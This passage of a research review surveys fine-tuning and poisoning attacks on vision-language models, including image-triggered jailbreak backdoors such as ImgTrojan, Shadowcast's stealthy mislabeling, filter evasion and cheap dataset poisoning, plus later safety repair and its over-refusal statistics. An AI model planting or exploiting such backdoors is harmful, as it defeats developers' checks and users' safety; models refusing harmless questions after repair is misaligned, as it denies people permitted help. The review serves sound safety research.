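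Yu and colleagues also tried ordinary harmful fine-tuning, with 145 examples from a public collection. The attack success rate reached 52.00%, but the model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, dropped from 61.13% to 45.01%. The study shows that fine-tuning can make a recent vision-language model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Because AdvBench's requests are text, the study doesn't show whether images in the training data would strengthen this effect.

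Few papers have studied deliberate attacks of this kind. Lee, Shu and Xiong wrote in *Compositional Unalignment* (November 2026) that researchers had so far removed a vision-language model's safety only through fine-tuning, and they cited only Gulati and Raval. They missed *Stealth Fine-Tuning*, but even with that paper included, only two models have been attacked this way, both with open weights and about 4 billion parameters. It is unknown whether a model a hundred times larger would react similarly.

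No one appears to have published a deliberate image-text attack on a closed model. Qi et al. and Betley et al. fine-tuned closed models on text alone. Researchers could not repeat Gulati and Raval's experiment unchanged through OpenAI's service, because the company's scan removes images of people and faces, and the Faces dataset contains only such images.

The published work on audio models concerns harmless data, which can still be damaging. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, the success rate of attacks on Kimi-Audio rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after the model was trained on harmless recordings whose wording was closest to that of harmful requests. Training on the same number of randomly chosen recordings raised it only to 5.38%. The audio encoders were frozen, so the damage must have arisen later in the model. It is not known how much more damage deliberately harmful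 recordings would do, and there seems to be no published fine-tuning attack on video models.

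## Can a few poisoned images in a large dataset do the same?

A few poisoned images can make a model respond harmfully to one particular picture, but nobody has shown that they cause the same broad damage as openly harmful training data. In the best-known experiment, one bad example among 9,198 was enough to make LLaVA-1.5 answer many harmful requests, but only if the attacker also supplied the right picture.

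Gulati and Raval chose all their training data and ran the training themselves, whereas someone who poisons a dataset controls only a few of its examples. The usual result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a developer who measures refusals before and after training will probably miss the backdoor.

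### One image among 9,198

*ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) took a dataset of images with detailed descriptions by GPT-4V and replaced some of the descriptions with a jailbreak prompt, leaving the images unchanged. A model trained on such a pair learns to output the prompt when asked to describe that picture. The attacker later uploads the picture and asks for a description. The model responds with the jailbreak prompt, so the prompt is already in the conversation when the attacker makes a harmful request, even though the attacker never typed it.

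The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA on 9,198 pairs, of which they had poisoned 92, 9, 5 or 1. For a single image, the harmful ratio is

$$p = \frac{1}{9{,}198} \approx 0.00011$$

or 0.011%. (One of their tables prints ratios a hundred times too small, because it adds a percent sign to fractions.) By comparison, the 247 harmful examples that Zong and colleagues found in LLaVA's own training data made up 0.037%, and Gulati and Raval's lowest ratio was 10%.

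The table gives attack success rates for two jailbreak prompts, here called A and B. The last column is BLEU, a captioning score that measures how closely the model's descriptions of clean images match the wording of the originals.

| Poisoned images | p | A, scored by ChatGPT | A, scored by Llama Guard | B, scored by ChatGPT | BLEU (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.8 | – | 8.8 | 6.81 |
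| 1 | 0.011% | 60.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 6.64 |
| 5 | 0.054% | 62.5 | 68.0 | 8.3 | 6.47 |
| 9 | 0.098% | 61.4 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 6.58 |
| 92 | 1.0% | 83.5 | 44.6 | 28.1 | 6.77 |

With prompt A, one poisoned image raised the rate by 51.2 points. With prompt B, neither one image nor nine had any effect, so the headline result depends on the prompt. It is also unclear whether adding more poisoned images strengthens the attack, because ChatGPT's scores for prompt A are highest with 92 images, while Llama Guard's fall steadily as the number of images grows. The researchers tested only harmful requests that a model had already answered under at least one simpler attack, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set of harmful requests.

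Captioning performance barely changed. Accuracy on 1,000 questions about images was also similar, at 43.9% without poisoned images and 44.4% with one, so routine quality checks would not have exposed the backdoor.

Other models were harder to poison. With nine images and prompt A, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA reached 27.3%, compared with 10.6% for plain harmful requests to the original model. Qwen-VL-Chat reached 23.1% with prompt A and 30.1% with B at a ratio of 1%, even though the researchers had picked requests on which the typed prompts always worked. They suggest that Qwen's chat format, which marks who is speaking, makes a jailbreak prompt less effective when it appears in the model's own reply.

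### What the poison leaves intact

The model still generally refused harmful requests. When the attacker skipped the description and sent the harmful request with the poisoned picture, the model trained on 92 poisoned images gave harmful answers 20.3% of the time with prompt A and 0.4% with prompt B. The original LLaVA gave harmful answers to 21.6% of plain requests. Typing prompt B into the model poisoned with prompt A worked 12.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% on the original LLaVA.

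The training had therefore taught the model to recite a text, and that text accounted for most of the attack's success. This effect is much narrower than the general loss of refusals after openly harmful fine-tuning. The attacker's gain is also limited, since typing prompt A into the original model already worked 48.6% of the time. The main advantage of using the picture is that the user's text contains nothing suspicious for a filter to detect.

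### Filtering and later clean training

Dataset builders often discard pairs whose image and caption do not match, using a similarity score from CLIP. Tao and colleagues found that 78% of their poisoned pairs would pass such a filter. However, the captions in this test also contained the original description, which helps them match the image. With these captions, the attack succeeded only 17.1% of the time with prompt A and 3.7% with prompt B. The researchers give no pass rate for the versions that worked better, so it is unclear whether the filter would miss the captions behind the 83.5% figure.

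They also trained the poisoned models further on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data:

| Attack (92 poisoned images) | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| A, after a description | 83.5 | 20.3 |
| A, request sent straight away | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| B, after a description | 28.1 | 39.6 |
| B, request sent straight away | 0.4 | 28.4 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the poison is hard to remove, because only one of the four rates fell much. But that rate was for the strongest attack, and it fell to about the level of the original LLaVA. The increases for prompt B may have little to do with the poison. The researchers suggest that clean instruction data made the model less likely to refuse, as ordinary visual training has done in other studies. Training an unpoisoned model on the same clean data would have tested this, but they report no such comparison.

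### Where the poison sits in the model

The link between a picture and a jailbreak prompt could form in the projector or in the language model. To find out which, Tao and colleagues repeated the training with 92 poisoned images, each time freezing all but one part of the model.

| Part trained | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Projector and whole language model | 83.5 | 28.1 |
| Projector only | 22.3 | 8.8 |
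| First four layers of the language model | 44.7 | 14.3 |
| Middle four layers | 65.2 | 62.7 |
| Last four layers | 44.9 | 31.6 |

Training the projector alone left the rates close to those of unpoisoned models, whereas training only four layers of the language model could produce a working backdoor. The researchers concluded that the backdoor lies mainly in the language model, especially its middle and later layers. The experiment shows where a backdoor can form when training is limited to certain parts, but it may form elsewhere when all the parts are trained together. A more direct test would be to train everything, then return one part at a time to its original weights and see when the backdoor disappears.

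Later experiments have put backdoors in every part of LLaVA-1.5. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, used a small patch of noise as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. The jailbreak worked 97.1% of the time whether training changed only the vision encoder or only the language model. *ProjLens* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.0% from training the projector alone, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and an oil-painting style as the trigger.

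The projector can therefore be enough, contrary to what ImgTrojan's results suggest, but the task in *ProjLens* was probably easier. The dataset had about ten times the share of poisoned examples, and the trigger changed the whole image. The model also only had to answer some requests and refuse others, rather than recite a particular paragraph, and it already tended to answer. Only 25% of its responses to test requests without the trigger were harmless before training, compared with 99% afterwards, so the projector had mostly learned when to refuse.

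Training only the projector doesn't seem to be enough for small triggers. In *ProjLens*, a small patch meant to make the model refuse worked only 1.5% of the time. In *BackdoorVLM*, a noise patch with the same purpose worked 99.6% of the time when training changed only the language model. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the contrast fits Tao and colleagues' view that the language model plays the larger part.

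Inside a projector, the backdoor can be surprisingly compact. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean training. In LLaVA-1.5, most of the five main directions of change lay within 30 degrees of their clean counterparts, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Let $\Delta W$ be the total change that poisoned training made to a weight matrix, and let the columns of $D$ be the mismatched directions. The researchers then removed those directions from the poisoned weights $W_{\text{bd}}$:

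$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W D D^{\top}$$

This cut the attack success rate to near zero in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. Keeping only the mismatched directions restored little of the attack, so the backdoor also depends on the rest of the update. The method requires the original weights and a few clean examples. Yang and colleagues estimated the clean directions from a short training run on those examples. Their attacks made the model output a fixed phrase, so the results don't show whether the method would also restore lost refusals.

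### Poison that changes descriptions

An attacker who uses ImgTrojan has to show the model the picture later. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, studied poisoning that affects ordinary users instead. Each poisoned pair has a photograph and a matching caption, so a person checking it would see nothing wrong. But they altered the pixels slightly so that the vision encoder's output resembled its output for a different subject. For example, the encoder's output for an altered photograph of Joe Biden, captioned with his name, resembles its output for a photograph of Donald Trump. After training on such pairs, the model identifies ordinary photographs of Trump as Biden.

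Adding 30 poisoned pairs to 3,500 clean training pairs was enough for the attacks to succeed more than 60% of the time. With 50 poisoned pairs, about 1.4% of the number of clean ones, LLaVA-1.5 confused the two politicians more than 95% of the time and mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Poisoning also led models to describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health, though a model trained only on clean data already described video games that way for about half the test images. Scores on two general visual tests hardly changed. Poisoned images made with a different model's encoder were usually less effective but still worked in most cases.

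None of these attacks removes refusals. A model that recommends junk food as nutritious may still refuse every harmful request, and a safety test built from such requests would show no change. These attacks count as successful when the model gives a false description, so their success rates are not comparable with ImgTrojan's.

### Newer models

*BackdoorVLM* tests both attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, at a poisoning ratio of about 1%. ImgTrojan's success rates were 99.7% and 100.0%, respectively. However, the benchmark simplifies the attack by pairing the trigger picture directly with harmful answers and adding refusals of similar requests without the picture. It also scores an answer by its opening words, which the model had learned in training. The result shows that a newer model can learn to stop refusing when shown a particular picture, but the benchmark doesn't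 repeat the original experiment, and no one appears to have done so on a model from 2025 or 2026.

In the same benchmark, Shadowcast had a success rate of 0.0% on both models when used to try to make them call cars bananas. The paper's explanation is that Shadowcast was designed for related subjects. This suggests a limit on the attack rather than a fault in the original results.

Image triggers were generally less reliable than text triggers. On Qwen2.5-VL, a faint picture blended over the whole image raised the jailbreak rate from 5.6% to 69.0%, and a small patch raised it from 15.4% to 37.2%. Text triggers worked at least 99.7% of the time on both models. When the poisoned examples contained both kinds of trigger, the models relied almost entirely on the text.

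*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extended attacks on descriptions to LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL. Earlier attackers had to choose the false description before training, but with this method they can choose it afterwards and add a matching pattern to any image. As with Shadowcast, the poison changes what the model says about a picture but not which requests it refuses.

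### Could an attacker reach the data?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They found that poisoning is possible in practice, but researchers often assume attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. This criticism applies more to the 5% and 10% rates in the projector and patch experiments than to a rate of one image in 9,198.

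Control of a small share of a dataset can be cheap to buy. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and replace its images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. After they warned the maintainers of ten vulnerable datasets, six adopted checksums, which can detect replaced images.

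This route does not suit ImgTrojan, which pairs an ordinary image with a new caption, because the buyer of a domain controls only the image. Tao and colleagues instead assume that the attacker uploads complete image-caption pairs to a shared collection and that the developer doesn't filter them strictly. That is plausible for a public collection, but the attacker can't be sure that a developer will choose those pairs.

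Evidence from text-only models suggests that adding more clean data may not prevent poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger made those models produce gibberish, not harmful answers. If image poisoning works the same way, the number of poisoned pairs matters more than $p$. ImgTrojan's results can't settle this because Tao and colleagues kept the dataset the same size throughout.

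## Does what is learned from text carry over to images, and the reverse?

Safety training on image-text pairs usually makes a vision-language model refuse harmful text as well. Researchers disagree about whether safety training on text alone protects a model against harmful images, and the answer seems to depend on the training method and the test. There is much less evidence about harmful training, and nobody appears to have fine-tuned a vision-language model on harmful text alone and then tested it with images.

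| Training data | Tested on text | Tested with images |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples, text only | Safer | Much safer in some studies, hardly changed in another |
| Safety examples, image-text pairs | Usually safer | Safer |
| Harmful examples, text only | Less safe | Apparently untested |
| Harmful examples, image-text pairs | Less safe | Less safe, probably more so than on text |

Developers would like text to be enough, because written safety examples are easier to collect than image-text pairs and faster to train on.

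### Text-only safety data and FigStep

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples that other researchers had compiled for Llama models, and another on VLGuard. They added the same 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's visual training data to both sets to prevent over-refusal. The table gives attack success rates.

| Safety data | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | VLGuard, harmless images | VLGuard, harmful images | FigStep |
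|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 78.27 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 |
| Text only | 0.00 | 8.90 | 85.13 | 56.57 | 87.00 |
| VLGuard | 0.00 | 13.08 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

After text-only training, the model refused every plain AdvBench request, but it still answered 435 of FigStep's 500 requests, compared with 452 before. Zong and colleagues concluded that text-only data is not enough for vision-language models. The training helped somewhat with VLGuard's harmful images, reducing successful attacks from 321 to 250 out of 442.

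The result for harmless images is the most surprising. The harmful instruction is in the text, so the model does not need to recognise any danger in the picture. Yet the model complied with 85% of these instructions, even though it had just learned to refuse harmful text. VLGuard's instructions differ from AdvBench's in subject and wording, which may explain part of this. But the result also suggests that the model had learned to refuse harmful text only when no image came with it.

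VLGuard's safety examples carried over to text much better, but they don't test learning from images alone, because about a thousand of the training images are harmless pictures paired with a harmful written instruction. Lee, Kim and colleagues found a much weaker effect on text when they mixed VLGuard into visual training, but their text tests were mostly jailbreak prompts. Image-text safety training therefore seems to help reliably with plain text requests and less reliably with jailbreaks.

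### Unlearning from text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, came to the opposite conclusion about text-only training, using the same LLaVA model and a newer version. Their method, textual unlearning, trains the language model to avoid harmful answers. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \mathrm{KL}(F_0 \,\|\, F_t)$$

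$\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the usual training loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training makes those answers less probable. The second term makes a refusal of the same request more probable. The third term limits changes to the model's other behaviour by penalizing it for moving away from the original model's predictions on harmless text.

The researchers trained LoRA matrices in the language model for 1,000 updates on harmful requests from the text dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. For comparison, they trained on image-text attacks, using either unlearning or ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. They tested the models on two sets of image attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces combines pictures of dangerous objects with generic questions about "the objects in the image", and miniJailBreakV mixes several attacks. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored by Llama Guard.

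| Training | Harmful text | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.22 | 75.69 | 37.50 |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.00 | 7.52 | 1.79 |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.11 | 28.47 | 21.03 |
| Refusals, FigStep | 15.11 | 61.11 | 38.22 |
| Refusals, JailBreakV | 9.78 | 7.86 | 6.79 |

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit and lengthens training from about 2 hours to nearly 15. But their image-text unlearning used only FigStep, which contains a single type of attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on JailBreakV, a broader image-text set, worked almost as well against Jailbreak in Pieces as textual unlearning did. The researchers acknowledge that the breadth of the data may therefore matter more than whether it includes images, but they did not try unlearning on JailBreakV.

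### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement. FigStep does not explain it either, because textual unlearning cut the attack success rate on FigStep from 53.84% to 5.7% in a blind rating by three volunteers, while Zong and colleagues' text-only training barely changed it. The rating was small. Each volunteer rated 252 answers across five versions of the model and three test sets, or about 17 per combination. The scoring also differed, since Zong and colleagues used keyword matching. Still, neither the small sample nor the scoring is likely to explain the gap between a drop of a few points and one of about 48 points.

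The harmless training data may be more important. Zong and colleagues took their 5,000 ordinary examples from a dataset that largely pairs questions about images with cooperative answers, while every refusal in the training data was a reply to text. The model could do well in training by refusing harmful text and answering whenever the input included an image. Chakraborty and colleagues trained only on text, so their model could not learn to treat an image as a cue to answer.

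The loss may also matter. Ordinary safety fine-tuning teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, which works only if the model reacts to the request. Unlearning also makes the harmful answer itself less probable, however the request arrives. Some of the printed answers fit this explanation. After textual unlearning, the model responded to a FigStep image about forged documents by first repeating the image's heading, which turned the harm in the image into text. It then called the activity illegal and declined to help.

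Unlearning may instead reduce harmful answers by damaging the model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, repeated the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and got high safety scores, but the model scored zero on the general image test MM-Vet and produced repetitive text, which is rarely harmful. Chakraborty and colleagues found no such collapse. Their model's accuracy on a large set of short questions about images was 68.54% after unlearning, compared with 68.17% before, and the answers they print are coherent. Different training settings may have caused the repetition in *VLSBench*, or the short questions may have failed to reveal it in Chakraborty and colleagues' model.

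Testing each loss with each harmless dataset would show which explanation is right. Chakraborty and colleagues report no results for ordinary fine-tuning on text-only refusals, which would allow the most direct comparison with Zong and colleagues' study.

### When the text is enough to refuse

Ordinary text-only fine-tuning also scored well in Hu, Liu and colleagues' tests. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's percentage of safe responses and its MM-Vet score. SafeBench is the set of requests used in FigStep.

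| Training | JailbreakV, jailbreak prompts | SafeBench | VLSafe | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.85 | 50.61 | 25.32 | 29.82 |
| Refusals, image-text pairs | 66.07 | 99.20 | 95.95 | 25.77 |
| Refusals, text only | 93.21 | 96.40 | 99.64 | 30.64 |
| Unlearning, text only | 90.35 | 99.80 | 99.46 | 0 |

The SafeBench result came from a different test than Zong and colleagues', which may explain why the two seem to conflict. In the version of SafeBench that Hu, Liu and colleagues used, the text repeated the harmful content of the image. They used a safety classifier to judge the image-text pairs and then the text alone. It flagged 54.80% of the pairs as unsafe, and in nearly all of these cases (54.40% of the total) it also flagged the text alone. The two rates were also less than one percentage point apart on three other test sets. A classifier that mostly ignored images would produce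 the same pattern, which is presumably why the researchers repeated the check with GPT-4o.

Their text-only training may also have included all-black images. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) follows their procedure and pairs every text example with one. This image contains no information, but it puts the model into roughly the state that a user's image would. Since a blank image alone can make LLaVA-1.5 answer questions it would otherwise refuse, learning to refuse with a black image attached could remove much of this weakness. A simple test would be to train on the same texts with and without the black image.

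Text-only training did worse than image-text training on VLSBench, whose 2,241 questions do not reveal the danger in the picture. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, likewise found that models gave far fewer safe responses when only the image made harmless text harmful than when the text was openly unsafe. They improved the results by transferring internal signals from unsafe text, without retraining the model itself. Text can thus supply part of what a model needs to handle such cases, even if text-only fine-tuning does not provide it.

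### Where the transfer might fail

A vision-language model can refuse a harmful description but not a picture of the same thing. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that this happens because the layers in which the language model recognises harmful words cannot interpret image vectors in the same way.

Researchers collected 20,531 pictures of subjects such as guns, alcohol and blood, generated a caption for each, and asked models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. LLaVA-1.6 refused for 51.94% of the captions about guns but only 1.95% of the pictures. Its base language model refused for 52.46% of the captions, so in this test visual training hardly affected refusals of text. The test is odd, though, because its pictures also include cigarettes and knives, and a model that describes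 a cigarette has not obviously failed.

To find the relevant layers, the researchers applied the model's output layer to the internal vector at each layer $j$, which gives a provisional probability $P_j(w)$ for every possible next word $w$. They then calculated

$$D_j(w) = \log \frac{P_j(w)}{P_{j-1}(w)}$$

and looked for the first layer where an apologetic word such as "sorry" gained more than any other. When they hid the harmful words from the model in those layers, refusals fell more than when they did so elsewhere. In the same layers, the vectors for a picture and its caption had low cosine similarity.

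Adding the caption's average vector to the image vectors brought back many refusals, especially in those layers. Xu, Pang and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but the added vector also brings in information from the caption, so the model may have been refusing the text.

Their training method, TGA, gives better evidence. During visual training, it pulls the internal vectors of an image towards those of its caption at every layer, with a related text as a guide. If $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ are the average vectors for the image, the caption and the related text, the added loss is

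$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \left[ -\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\!\left(1 + e^{\cos(R_j, C_j) - \cos(I_j, C_j)}\right) \right]$$

The first term rewards similarity between the image and its caption, and the second penalises the model if the related text is closer to the caption than the image is. The method uses LLaVA's ordinary training images and no visual safety examples, yet the resulting model refused to describe 30.83% of the gun pictures. Across the seven subjects, its refusal rate on pictures was between 53% and 77% of the base language model's rate on captions.

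The database of related texts contained 5,000 harmful ones, which could trigger refusals by themselves. However, the TGA-trained model still refused more than LLaVA-1.5 when it received no related text, and adding related text to LLaVA-1.5's prompts barely helped. Xu, Pang and colleagues also report that TGA beats textual unlearning, but the baseline they name is Chakraborty and colleagues' version trained on FigStep images, so the comparison does not show that TGA is better than unlearning from text.

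### Do text and images share safety neurons?

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons models use to refuse harmful text are also used when only the image is harmful. They paired harmful pictures with a single neutral instruction that asked for the steps needed to perform the activity shown. Switching off these text neurons lowered refusals by an average of 20 percentage points. Switching off the few image neurons had effects ranging from a 6.9-point fall in refusals to a 24-point rise.

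Models therefore seem to refuse harmful text and harmful images partly through the same mechanism, but it works better when the harmful content is written rather than pictured. With the neutral instruction, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the image was a harmful picture and 89.2% when it contained harmful writing. This difference fits Xu, Pang and colleagues' explanation, since writing in an image may reach the language model in a form closer to ordinary text.

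The neurons do not always control the decision to refuse. In some models, switching them off mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and the models kept refusing in other words. Li, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that text safety occupies about five directions in a model's internal space, while visual safety needs at least 50. The evidence for the figure of five is weak. Removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusals by only five points, so most of the model's tendency to refuse text must lie elsewhere. The experiments also changed only the language model, so they do not show what happens in the vision encoder and projector.

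### Ominous pictures, neutral questions

Safety training normally shows a model what to refuse. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more cautious without any refusals in the training data. They had GPT-4o-mini turn summaries of AI safety papers into descriptions of menacing scenes, with details such as dark lighting and surveillance cameras, and generated 700 images from these descriptions. They then wrote 4,200 questions and answers about the images. A typical question asks what the picture shows. They used a filter meant to remove questions and answers that mentioned danger or passed judgement.

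The idea comes from emergent misalignment. If narrow training on bad answers can make a model harmful in general, repeated exposure to threatening scenes might make it wary in general. The researchers trained four models with LoRA for five passes over the data and used GPT-4o to score their answers to three sets of image attacks. The table gives average attack success rates for the oldest and newest of the four models.

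| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.71 | 38.77 |
| VLGuard | 23.97 | 14.37 |
| Neutral questions about ominous images | 23.76 | 14.18 |

The new data worked as well as VLGuard on average, although VLGuard was better on FigStep. Models trained on the new data refused only 1.82% and 2.62% of harmless questions, compared with 12.65% and 8.95% after training on VLGuard. This result is surprising because ordinary visual training also consists of harmless questions about pictures, yet it tends to make models less safe.

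It is less clear that the pictures caused the change. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers from the descriptions used to generate the images, and those descriptions were full of ominous language. The filter judged neutrality together with clarity and consistency, so a clear and consistent answer could pass despite some threatening language. The models may have learned caution from that language, or from the general style of GPT-4o-mini's answers, since GPT-4o-mini has also had safety training.

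Yang and colleagues also compared their image data with text-only safety data and with a mixture of both. The image data gave the lowest attack success rates in all four models. They attribute this to text-only training changing only the language model and not the visual pathway. But their image training also froze the vision encoder and updated only the language model, so this cannot be the reason. The datasets differed in both text and images, and either difference could have helped.

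The researchers looked for the new caution inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many separate features. Strengthening one feature made the original model safer, and weakening it made the trained model less safe. They had picked this feature from 1,000 candidates because it had these two effects, so the result shows that such a feature exists but is weak evidence that the training worked by strengthening the feature.

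### What about harmful text?

The effects of harmful training are best established when both the training data and the test are text. Qi and colleagues used such training to make models comply with harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues used it to make models misbehave more broadly. The evidence on harmful image-text pairs comes mainly from one small model trained by Gulati and Raval, which became misaligned on both text-only tests and tests with images, but more so on those with images. Ordinary visual training adds some evidence that effects carry over to text, since it often makes models less likely to refuse harmful text requests even when nobody is trying to weaken their refusals.

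The missing experiment is to fine-tune a vision-language model on harmful text alone and test it with images. Betley and colleagues, and Yu, Zhao and colleagues, used only text to fine-tune models that accept images, but they tested them with text questions. In the closest result, training the audio models on harmless transcripts made one less safe against spoken requests and another safer.

The neuron experiments suggest that fine-tuning on harmful text would also weaken refusals of harmful images. Switching off the text neurons lowered refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average across prompts with no image and with several kinds of image. The effects of harmful training may even carry over to images more easily than those of safety training. To refuse a harmful picture, a model has to detect the danger and then act on it. Text-only safety training may improve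 only the second step, but harmful text could weaken refusals by disrupting that step alone.

Fine-tuning changes far more than those neurons, so this remains a prediction. Training a copy of the model on the same questions and answers without the photographs would test it, but Gulati and Raval's study did not include this control.

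## Can safety training repair the damage?

Further training on examples of refusals can make a vision-language model refuse nearly all the harmful requests in several standard tests. But the repaired model usually refuses more harmless requests too, and its refusals may depend on superficial features such as the first word of a question. Nobody seems to know whether the repair would last through another round of harmful fine-tuning.

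### How VLGuard was built

Zong and colleagues took VLGuard's 2,000 training images from five existing collections. They used 900 Flickr photographs from a privacy dataset, 500 hateful memes, 300 pictures of things such as weapons and cigarettes, 200 misleading adverts and 100 political memes.

A version of GPT-4 with vision then judged whether each image was harmful, using categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's policies. For each harmful image, it wrote one instruction and a refusal. For each harmless image, it wrote an ordinary question with an answer, and a harmful instruction with a refusal. Because each harmless image appears with both, the model being trained has to read the text to know whether to refuse. One of the harmful images offers a cure for ringing in the ears. The instruction is to follow its advice, and the target answer is a refusal explaining that medical guidance should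 come from a professional.

The paper's text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless training images, but one of its tables reverses these numbers. The table is probably right, because its counts for each kind of harm add up to 1,023. Using the table's numbers, there are $1{,}023 + 2 \times 977 = 2{,}977$ pairs of instructions and answers.

A developer can train a finished model on VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary examples from the model's original visual training. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. A developer can also mix VLGuard into the visual training itself, where it makes up about 0.3% of the data in LLaVA-1.5's second stage. The table gives the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B did not refuse. Lower is better in every row except the last.

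| Test | Original | VLGuard afterwards | VLGuard mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 90.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VLGuard, harmful instruction with harmless image | 87.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.62 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| AdvBench, with suffix | 78.27 | 13.08 | 10.58 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 26.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| XSTest, safe | 91.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

Both repaired versions refused every FigStep request, and Llama Guard's scores are consistent with this. The VLGuard results are weaker evidence, because the test and training images come from the same five collections and the same GPT-4 prompt produced the instructions for both.

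The safety training carried over to a kind of harm it didn't cover. Zong and colleagues repaired the model with 500 images, none related to privacy, and it refused every privacy-related harmful image in the test. The repair was less complete for MiniGPT-v2, which still answered 12.37% of questions about harmful images when trained on VLGuard after its visual training, and 10.18% when VLGuard was part of that training.

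When Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to LLaVA's original data for mixed training, they apparently did not remove the 247 examples that Llama Guard had flagged as harmful. The model still became much safer, so around 2,000 refusals seem to have outweighed a few hundred harmful examples in the same training run.

### Refusing harmless questions

The 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA were needed to keep the model from refusing many more safe questions. When Zong and colleagues trained the finished model on VLGuard alone, the share of XSTest's 250 safe questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. With the ordinary examples added, it answered 80.8%. Text-only examples from Alpaca worked equally well, at 81.1%. The ordinary examples also made the model slightly less safe. It answered none of XSTest's unsafe questions after training on VLGuard alone, but 6.0% of them when the LLaVA examples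 were added. Scores on two tests of questions about images hardly changed in any of these versions.

An 80.8% answer rate on XSTest is respectable, given that the base language model answered only 74.0%, but XSTest has no images. Guo and colleagues asked repaired LLaVA models to describe VLGuard's harmless pictures, and the models often refused. They also refused many harmless text questions adapted from MM-SafetyBench, though this second test is less convincing because some questions referred to missing pictures and could not be answered. Guo and colleagues concluded that over-refusal is the main reason repaired models do so well on jailbreak tests.

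*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the LLaVA model with VLGuard data mixed into its training refused harmless questions. It refused 4.48% of those in VLGuard's own test set, compared with 0.36% for the original model, and 68.68% of those from another safety dataset, compared with 14.72%. The over-refusal therefore looks minor if one tests only with questions like those in the training data.

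The problem can be worse in newer models. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* applied VLGuard to two models released in 2024 and tested them on harmless questions, each with a matching picture, a white image or no image. The table gives their refusal rates after the repair.

| Model | Matching picture | White image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.57 | 42.15 | 17.62 |
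| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.50 | 48.65 | 37.95 |

Both models refused most often when the image was blank. Qwen2-VL seems to have learned in part to refuse whenever there is an image. InternVL2.5 refused almost as often without an image, so its over-refusal is more general. The paper's explanation, excessive caution about images, does not fully account for it.

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme result. Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image-text questions that can look dangerous, from 21.0% to 95.0%. It also lowered the model's average score on five general tests from 77.98 to 16.94.

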